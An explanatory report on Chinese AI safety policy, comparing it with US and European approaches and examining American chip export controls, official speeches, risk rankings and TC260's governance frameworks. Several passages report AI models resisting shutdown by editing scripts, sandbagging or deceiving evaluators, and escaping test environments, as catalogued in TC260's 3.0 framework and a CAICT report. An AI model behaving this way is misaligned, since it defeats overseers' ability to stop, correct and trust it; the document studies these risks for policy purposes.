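# China's position on AI safety compared with American and European approaches, and the effect of chip export controls on international agreement

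## Who makes AI policy in China, and what export controls are

On Monday 16 November 2026, the US government issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to rent the advanced American chips they are not allowed to buy, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Three days later, President Xi Jinping met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

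American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips these systems need, on national security grounds. Over roughly the same period, Chinese officials have begun to speak of severe dangers from AI, including loss of human control, in terms close to those American and European researchers use. Observers disagree about how far the Chinese state's actions match this language, and about whether the chip restrictions make an agreement on AI between the two governments more or less likely. To follow either argument, a reader needs to know who decides what in China, which official documents have legal force, and what the chip controls cover.

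### The Party, the cabinet and the ministries

The Communist Party and the Chinese state are two hierarchies, with the Party above the state. The Party steers the ministries through Party commissions above them and Party committees inside them. Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that real political power lies with the Party, regardless of how the government is formally organised.

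Two men just below Xi are important to AI policy. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Party commission that oversees the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and science. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Xi chose this split to balance the portfolios of senior leaders and has not put all of AI under one chain of command.

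The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the major development plans, including the 2017 plan for a new generation of AI and the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through the economy. The agencies below it write almost all of the detailed regulation.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, is the most important of those agencies. It has led the drafting and enforcement of binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, and for most of the past five years the agency worried mainly about the political content models might produce. According to Sheehan, its concerns have widened over the last two years or so to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks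 and the risks of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

Two technical bodies work under the CAC. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts specifications for how companies should test their models. It also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, the closest thing China has to an official catalogue of AI risks. CNCERT is the national centre for responding to computer emergencies.

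The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the government. The leadership apparently gave it this job after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind, but never announced the decision. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair runs a working group for this, but could not confirm it. The NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023, which is better evidence of its influence.

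Several ministries hold smaller pieces:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and advises the leadership on where the science is going.
- The Ministry of Commerce runs China's own export controls, though the NDRC can step in on sensitive cases.
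- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China abroad, and its arms control department coordinates its work on AI. It has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the other agencies.
- The Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber weaknesses.

State-affiliated research institutes work alongside the ministries. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, evaluates models and helps set industry standards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds and tests models. Tsinghua University in Beijing supplies many of the scholars who advise the leadership, and the foreign ministry relies on the university's institute for AI governance. These people influence rules before they are issued. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, traced the terms and requirements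 of Chinese AI regulations back to academics, bureaucrats and journalists who had shaped them.

In February 2025 a group of these institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it was a coalition whose main work was to represent China in international discussions. It resembles the British and American institutes only loosely, and does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

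Companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek help to write the rules they must obey, so regulators and industry are not clearly separate sides. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to the second version of TC260's framework.

Despite these bodies, China has no agency that combines expertise in evaluating the most advanced models with authority across the fields they affect. The Asia Society paper makes the same criticism of the US government, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the testing expertise but examines models only if their makers agree.

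### Which documents bind anyone

China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* sets out four ranked levels of Chinese law, from the Constitution down to the rules of individual departments. Much of what foreign commentators quote about AI does not belong to any of these levels.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binding, and second only to the Constitution |
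| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Binding within the issuer's powers |
| Mandatory national standard | State standards authorities | Binding on technical details |
| Recommended standard | TC260 and other committees | Voluntary on paper |
| Framework or guideline | TC260, ministries | Not binding |
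| Plan or opinion | State Council, Party bodies | Directs officials, and creates no direct legal duty for companies |
| Speech or article | Leaders and ministers | No legal force |

China has no single AI law. As Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains, general statutes provide the foundation, and most AI-specific obligations come from measures that the CAC and other agencies have issued for one technology at a time. Scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws, but these drafts have no legal effect.

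The table is misleading in two places if read too literally. A voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice when a regulator uses it to decide what to approve. A company has to file a model with the CAC before launching it in China, and the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, points out that the model must meet the CAC's standards to be approved. A developer that ignores a "recommended" test may therefore be unable to launch its model there.

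The bottom row is also a problem, because a speech by Xi creates no duty for any company, yet officials treat it as an instruction about what to work on next. The government's 2024 plan for AI standards, translated by CSET as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), opens with the aim of carrying out directives from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. So a speech can be the first step towards a rule, or it can lead nowhere, and readers can't tell which from its wording.

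### One word for safety and security

English-speaking researchers usually separate AI safety, which concerns accidents and unintended behavior, from security, which concerns adversaries. The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both.

Xi's remark in Shenzhen about the risks of AI can fairly be translated with either "safety" or "security". In Xinhua's official English, Xi wanted the two countries to guard against "safety risks", while EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported a call to address "security risks". The first version sounds like a proposal for engineers to share what they know about unreliable systems, but the second could just as easily concern hackers, spies or threats to the state. The law firm Morrison Foerster uses both words for TC260's September 2026 document, listing it under the title "Framework for Artificial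 Intelligence Security Governance" and calling it the AI Safety Governance Framework in the description beneath.

The translation of *anquan* matters because in Chinese official use the word includes the political security of the Party. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wrote in a CAC magazine that rumours and harmful content made with AI threaten China's "political, institutional and ideological security" (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). The technical standards use the word in the same sense. The China Media Project examined a 2025 standard that lists 31 risks for developers to guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One of the standard's drafters helped write a set of sample questions that treats support for human rights as a possible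 threat to state power.

The China Media Project took this as a reason to distrust claims that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. The warning is sound, but it does not show that *anquan* never means what a Western researcher would hope. Sheehan and Singer found passages in TC260's second framework on weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, alongside the usual concern with political content. Paul Triolo thinks *anquan* has mostly meant public safety and social stability, but that this is beginning to change (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). The particular risks a Chinese document lists and the tests it requires are therefore a better guide to its meaning than its title.

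In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). American documents since then may use the phrase for ordinary AI, though researchers normally reserve it for systems far more capable than people.

### Frontier models, chips and licences

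Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was frontier in 2024 is no longer frontier in 2026. Discussions of catastrophic risk focus on these models because new abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear in them first.

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. A developer can keep that file on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the file, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall it. A model released this way is called open-weight, even if its training data and method remain private. DeepSeek, Moonshot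 and several other leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run an AI model. Training consists of an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions. Advanced AI chips matter because each one performs many of these at once and exchanges results quickly with thousands of others. A developer with weaker chips can link more of them together, but this takes more electricity and engineering time. Huawei has done this with a system of up to 8,192 chips. Chinese practitioners told Alvin Graylin in July 2026 that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that training at the frontier still relied largely on foreign hardware. Every answer to a user and every safety test also uses compute.

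An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, usually for a stated use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and for which destinations. The seller applies, and BIS can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. A "ban" reported in newspapers is often a licence requirement combined with a policy of refusing applications. This matters for diplomacy because an administration can relax or tighten such a policy without a new act of Congress.

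Licence requirements can also apply to chips outside China. The November rule extends them to chips in foreign data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its announcement of the rule, BIS (2026) used the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the same advanced AI chips as before.

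### Stated concern and policy

The evidence on China's position includes speeches, standards, laws, the conduct of companies, tests of their models and the record of diplomatic talks. The evidence on the chip rules also includes figures on sales, smuggling and computing capacity. It is often hard to distinguish what officials say worries them from what they have decided to do about it. Chen's article called for faster progress on specific AI laws, which is evidence that a minister was concerned and that he found existing law inadequate. Singer and colleagues suspected that Beijing backed CnAISDA largely to secure a place in international discussions. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin reported that regulators still understood "safety" as information control and that AI companies gave loss of control almost no priority, but Triolo, at the same conference, called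 Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking. Both may be right, since Graylin was describing what officials enforce and Triolo was describing what Xi had said.

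## What Chinese leaders and government papers say about AI risk

Chinese officials have called for AI to stay under human control since at least July 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world had to keep the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He said people should be able to press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes the speech among about a dozen statements. The memo is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence. Xi Jinping made no known public mention of losing control of AI until a speech in July 2026. Several longer Chinese texts appeared between the two speeches, but the concern about control in them does not increase steadily over time.

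### The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is mostly about harm that people might do with AI, such as terrorists and organised criminals misusing it, governments manipulating opinion or meddling in another country's affairs, and developers leaking personal data or building in discrimination. One clause calls for "R&D entities" to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without explaining how people might lose it.

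The ministry also asked for a testing system based on risk levels, open-source AI for the public, and UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. It did not mention cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it did not say at what point a developer should stop.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), released on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, is more practical. The tenth of its 13 points, on safety, calls for prompt risk assessment, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, emergency response, and more research into making models interpretable (so that people can work out why a model gave a particular answer). Another point proposes platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments.

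Governments could carry out much of this plan, but it leaves out the 2023 sentence about human control and keeps only "controllability" among its general aims. It also leaves out terrorists and does not mention weapons. *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that follows AI safety in China, adds that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and assigned no public body to implement it.

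Several speakers at the same conference went further than the plan. Premier Li Qiang argued that humanity should always control AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that systems that control their own training might develop in ways people could not predict or control. The drafters almost certainly knew about these dangers, so they probably chose to leave them out of a plan addressed to the world.

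### The arms control white paper

On 27 November 2025 the State Council's information office issued a white paper on arms control. A white paper sets out government policy, so it carries more weight than the Action Plan. In the chemical weapons section of the English text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government calls the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals (those with civilian and military uses) an increasingly prominent concern. It also mentions a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China held with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

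In *AI Safety in China #24*, Concordia AI says it believes this is the first central government policy document to single out that danger. The document's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats do not mention risks from AI. The omission is odd in the biological section, which warns that new biotechnologies are becoming easier to misuse. Concordia AI suggests this may be only because the government wanted to advertise its workshop, and notes that Chinese government bodies have referred to AI's biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

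The white paper's section on military AI requires people to take ultimate responsibility for weapons and to keep them under control, so that the weapons do not act without authorisation. China promises not to enter an AI arms race, though in the same sentence it says it will go on developing its "military intelligence" in line with global trends. Control here means a commander's authority over a weapon. The section does not discuss the separate problem of a general-purpose model escaping its developer's control.

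### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened WAIC on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended in person (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that Xi had until then made his fullest remarks on AI at Politburo study sessions, from which outsiders saw only summaries.

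In his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) made four recommendations, the first on openness and the second on safety. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "always under human control". Near the end he said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noticed how early safety came. Chinese leaders had usually left it to the end of a speech or mentioned it briefly with other governance topics.

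The Chinese term for "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控). Arcesati finds it more interesting than *kekong* (可控), "controllable", which has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. *Shikong* is harder to read in those ways, but it is still vague. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing of the term as applied to AI. Its own explanation covers people losing the ability to manage machines, as well as machines that stop following rules or human wishes, which would include a faulty delivery robot.

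Xi also referred to "inherent and secondary risks", and Arcesati thinks "inherent" may point to flaws in the design of models. CAICT had used the same pair of terms six months earlier in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance. The report listed poisoned training data and false answers as inherent problems, along with an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials. It listed discrimination, misinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots as secondary. If Xi's speechwriters meant what CAICT meant, the phrase covers loss of control as well as many ordinary product defects.

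Along with his call for control, Xi said countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not place one country's security above that of others. He named no country. He wanted the rules to come from consensus, with an important role for the UN.

He also asked countries to encourage open source. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) noted speculation that safety concerns might force regulators to stop Chinese companies releasing open models, but took the speech as a sign that China would not abandon them. Kendra Schaefer, also of the consultancy, still expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. That would make sense, because most of the protection has to come before release. An emergency response cannot switch off a model that thousands of people have already copied, a problem Xi did not address.

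He also did not mention CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or superintelligence, or say which agency would run the early-warning system. His new commitments were all to other countries, mainly developing ones. They included 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

### How CAICT ranks loss of control

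CAICT published a different report on 24 November 2025, three days before the white paper. This report is a better guide to priorities than the diplomatic texts because it ranks the risks. According to Concordia AI, CAICT weighed the severity of each harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it. CAICT gave high priority to severe harms that are likely and already visible in current systems, and medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries.

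CAICT gives medium-to-low priority to the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). It accepts that the harm would be very severe, but considers loss of control unlikely in the near term and says the technology is immature. It recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

This method almost automatically ranks future dangers low, because a technology that does not yet exist scores low on both likelihood and maturity. Anyone who thinks safeguards take years to develop would want to start before the technology matures, and CAICT partly concedes this by recommending preparation.

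The November report did not discuss CBRN misuse, which surprised Concordia AI after Yu's warning in July. The January 2026 report mentions biological and chemical weapons in passing, as an example of an event whose probability companies find hard to calculate. It refers to foreign research on deceptive models and says that technology might escape control. It also says that governments worldwide had shifted their attention from large-scale risks to practical ones that hold industry back.

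CAICT's testing had narrowed similarly. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding recalls that CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as models' desire for power and hostility to humanity. The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

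This ranking is fairly strong evidence that CAICT did not treat loss of control as urgent in late 2025. It is weaker evidence about the government as a whole, since CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes AI in industry. The ranking is also a year old, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks from AI.

### Worry, diplomacy or chips

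Observers offer three main explanations for the official language: Chinese leaders may be worried about AI, may be courting developing countries, or may want relief from American chip controls. All three could be true at once, so it helps to ask which parts of the texts each one explains.

MIRI's memo makes the best case that Chinese leaders are sincerely concerned about AI risk. It quotes an ambassador, a vice premier, the premier and the president, speaking to different audiences over three years. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The memo also shows that scientists close to the government, including Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, have warned of deceptive models and human extinction.

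Xi's choice of audiences supports this explanation too. Arcesati notes that he raised loss of control at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general in January 2026. That session had no foreign audience. In November he made the case for human control to Trump, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

But MIRI chose the quotations in its memo to make a case. The memo includes Xi's call for a global framework but omits his complaint about national security. It quotes Li on the need for coordination, but not his remark in the same news report about a shortage of chips. Its most alarming lines come from scientists, and no official it quotes speaks of extinction. Concordia AI found the same gap between experts and officials at the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator, the CAC, organises. In November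 2025 an expert committee there wrote about threats to human survival and proposed that countries halt the deployment of models in an emergency, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

The China Media Project bases its sceptical case on what Chinese regulators enforce. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 also helped write the standard that lists violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. The group also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and praised the government's efforts instead, though Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety. These findings are good evidence of what "safe" means when a regulator approves a chatbot, but a government that censors chatbots can also worry about losing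 control of them. The group also wrote this a year before Xi used the word *shikong* ("loss of control"), which has much less to do with censorship than *anquan* ("safety" or "security") does.

China's effort to court developing countries explains the most specific parts of the texts. Xi launched the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, and in his 2026 speech he offered training and technology just after welcoming WAICO, China's new AI cooperation body. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes the speech as a pitch for China's version of global governance. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) treats "open source" and "inclusive AI" as part of the same argument. Schaefer adds a commercial motive, since free Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

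This explanation accounts less well for the warnings themselves. When ministers from China met counterparts from more than 30 countries and international organisations at WAIC in 2025, the official summaries stressed unequal access to AI and gave safety little attention. If these governments mainly want access, warnings about losing control of AI do little to win them over. Lu suggests that the warnings are meant instead for the researchers and former heads of state who have called for binding limits on AI. She thinks China has more reason to show that it shares their concerns now that its models are close to the frontier, and leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic. Domestic reasons may also have mattered. On Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), the speakers gave them as much weight as geopolitics in explaining why Xi came.

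The case that China wants relief from American controls rests on a complaint that turns up in all four texts.

| Text | On control of AI | On restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | "Controllability" as a general aim | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
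| White paper, November 2025 | Weapons under human control | Wants an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "Forestall loss of control" | Opposes "overstretching the national security concept" |

Li was more direct at WAIC in 2025. In remarks that also covered the risks of AI, he named an insufficient supply of AI chips as a bottleneck, according to the Reuters report *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the hopeful voices in MIRI's memo, argues that Washington should stop treating every question of AI governance as part of containing China. The argument appears in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua CISS collection on AI in China and the United States.

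The complaint is persistent, but it may not explain the warnings. In the white paper, China also objects to excessive restrictions on developing countries' use of chemical materials and equipment, so it habitually makes such complaints in its diplomacy on technology. None of the four texts makes safety cooperation conditional on access to chips.

China's future decisions could show which of these explanations is right better than more speeches could, particularly if those decisions require China to give something up. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend AI development in extreme cases. A law granting that power would be strong evidence of concern, especially if officials used it against a leading Chinese company.

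Limits on open models would be harder to interpret. They would reduce China's influence abroad, which counts against the diplomatic explanation, but Arcesati warns that Beijing might impose them to stop its know-how leaking out. Barring foreigners from a model while leaving it freely available in China would protect technology but do little to prevent loss of control. Limits that also applied in China and depended on what the model can do would be much better evidence of concern about safety.

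If Chinese officials warn about AI risk mainly to bargain over chip controls, we should expect them to stop when Washington loosens the controls, or to start offering safety measures in exchange for export licences.

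## What China's safety frameworks and technical standards say

TC260, the standards committee under China's internet regulator, the CAC, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework lists far more dangers than Xi's speeches do and recommends how to respond to each. The editions share roughly the same structure, so readers can follow a single risk from one to the next.

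TC260 released the third edition of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. The release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the CAC as the guiding authority and lists research institutes and companies among the drafters. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the second edition, argues that the CAC uses these yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

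Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. But Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising them, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

### How the framework is built

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three classes, which cover faults in the technology, harm from its use, and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. The second edition added the class for effects on society.

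| Class | What it covers | An example from 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Faults in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | A model hides its abilities from the people testing it |
| Application | Harm that arises when people put AI to use | An agent uses a tool it has no permission to use |
| Secondary | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | AI escapes human control |

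Xi used the same terms, "inherent" and "secondary", in his Shanghai speech two months earlier. Loss of control appears under both headings in version 3.0, which supports the reading that Xi meant his phrase to include it.

Each class of risk, such as inherent risks or application risks, has its own set of technical countermeasures. Other chapters recommend policies for government and industry, including regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under supervision without the usual penalties for mistakes.

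Version 2.0 introduced a way of grading risks, and 3.0 keeps it. The grade depends on where and how widely people use a system, and on how intelligent it is. A chatbot that writes adverts for one shop would presumably get a low grade, and a capable agent running a regional power grid a high one. Higher grades require stricter safeguards. Sheehan and Singer found the grading scheme in 2.0 rather general and bureaucratic. TC260 expected each industry's regulators to adapt it.

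TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) addressed its advice to developers, service providers, users in important fields and the general public. Version 3.0 instead divides its guidance by stage of work: developing a model, building and deploying an application, running it, and using it. State television's report on the new version, carried in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), says companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal, while government departments improve the rules, standards and monitoring.

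Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped to draft 3.0, said in the same report that for this checking, companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, said that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' guardrails. All three are basic inherent risks, so at least part of the scheme is not yet in place.

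One entry in 3.0 compares open and closed models. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them and the maker alone designs the safety rules. It also criticises open models, because users can remove or weaken the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy at once. In a longer version of Wen's interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that 3.0 prohibits certain acts when downloading and using open models.

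In the other entry, on the safety of computing equipment, TC260 warns that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. Version 1.0 made nearly the same complaint, so American chip controls have been on China's official list of AI safety risks since the first edition, alongside backdoors and stolen model weights. Their inclusion shows how much *anquan* can cover. An American negotiator who proposed talks on "AI safety" and expected to leave chips out could find that China already counts chip controls as part of the subject.

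### Loss of control, from ethics to engineering

In the first edition, TC260 classed loss of control as an ethical risk that might arise in the future. It warned that AI might one day gather resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. It recommended effective emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields, but did not explain how these would work on a system with such abilities. Even so, Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, credited the first edition with a substantial treatment of frontier risks, which was new for a Chinese standards body in 2024.

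The second edition proposed more remedies. TC260 added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI and put human control first, saying that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations it suggested circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong, and "one-click control". Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important changes.

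Version 3.0 of TC260's framework treats part of the loss-of-control problem as a present risk. Escape from human control is still listed as a secondary risk, but the chapter on inherent risks now has an entry for models that behave in ways people don't expect. The entry covers models that break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or get round safeguards to finish a task. It also covers models that deceive evaluators, hide what they can do or refuse a user's instructions.

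A box beside the entry gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming a model or a company:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with the task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better assessment.
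- Some exploited weaknesses in their test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

The committee concludes that such behaviour puts in doubt whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety tests are valid.

This is probably the most important change in the three editions, because the new description could become a test that a regulator requires. An engineer can test whether a model disables a shutdown script, but nobody knows how to test for the self-awareness or wish for power described in 1.0. TC260 would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

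The examples also weaken the case for the second edition's remedy, one-click control, which works only if the system obeys the command. The first item in the box describes models that did not obey, and the third describes models that had already got into other people's computers, where the operator has no stop button. Stop buttons are still worth having, but they need protection from the model and testing against one that is trying to keep working.

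TC260 treats cyberattacks similarly in a separate entry under application risks. It describes criminals who use AI to attack networks, and also agents that form an intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. A rule against malicious users would not prevent the second kind of attack, because the user has asked for nothing wrong. TC260 says that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and have broken through the limits of their test environments.

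The preface to 3.0 goes further, saying that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. Ten months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control only a medium-to-low priority. CAICT and the body that drafted 3.0 answer to different parts of the government, so the difference may reflect a disagreement between them as much as a change of mind. The incidents in the box would give either body reason to revise its view.

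The framework also shows Xi's influence. One of its five principles calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Xi proposed the same four measures for the same purpose in Shanghai in July. The framework included them within two months of his speech, though so far only as a principle.

Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reasonably asks whose control Xi means by "human control", and argues that the party-state's more immediate worry is its own command over information, data and social order. There is support for this in 3.0, where TC260 lists the output of illegal information as a consequence of bad training data and of attacks on a model's guardrails. In China, illegal information includes political content that the Party forbids. But the entry on models that deceive their evaluators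 would make little sense as a censorship rule, because it describes a fault that any government or company would want to know about.

### CBRN misuse, and a remedy that hardly moved

TC260 usually lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, whereas the English abbreviation CBRN includes radiological weapons instead of missiles. In version 1.0 of its framework, the committee warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use these weapons. It recommended that developers keep sensitive information about them out of training data and that providers get better at tracing what people ultimately use their systems for.

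In the second edition, the committee explained the danger in more detail, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons. Here "loss of control" means the spread of dangerous knowledge, though Chinese documents also use the phrase for a model escaping its operators. The committee added that terrorists might get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. Sheehan and Singer say the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training.

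Framework 2.0 recommends excluding sensitive data from training, as TC260 had already done a year earlier. This does not fit the new threat very well, because filtering the training data does nothing about a document that the model finds afterwards. A filter strict enough to remove everything useful to a weapon-maker would also remove a good deal of ordinary biology and chemistry. If the model is open-weight, anyone who has the missing material can train the model on it.

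CBRN misuse is much less prominent in the opening of TC260's third edition (3.0), where the preface and principles do not name these weapons. The preface highlights cyberattacks and self-improving AI, and the principles call for research into internationally agreed guidelines on "catastrophic risks", a term that would naturally include weapons of mass destruction. State television's report and Wen's comments in China Daily do not mention the weapons either. Lee writes that the CAC's latest framework recognises biological risks from AI, but the news report Lee's article links to is dated 1 September, two weeks before 3.0 came out.

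The opening of 3.0 shows that TC260 thought the year's new developments were in agents and cyberattacks. This is not evidence that the committee has stopped worrying about weapons, which it discussed in both earlier editions.

### How a recommendation becomes a standard

A framework matters most to companies when its recommendations become standards, because regulators can test a product against a standard. In January 2025, four months after the framework's first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put it into practice. By that October, according to Sheehan and Singer, some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-made content, were final and in effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks.

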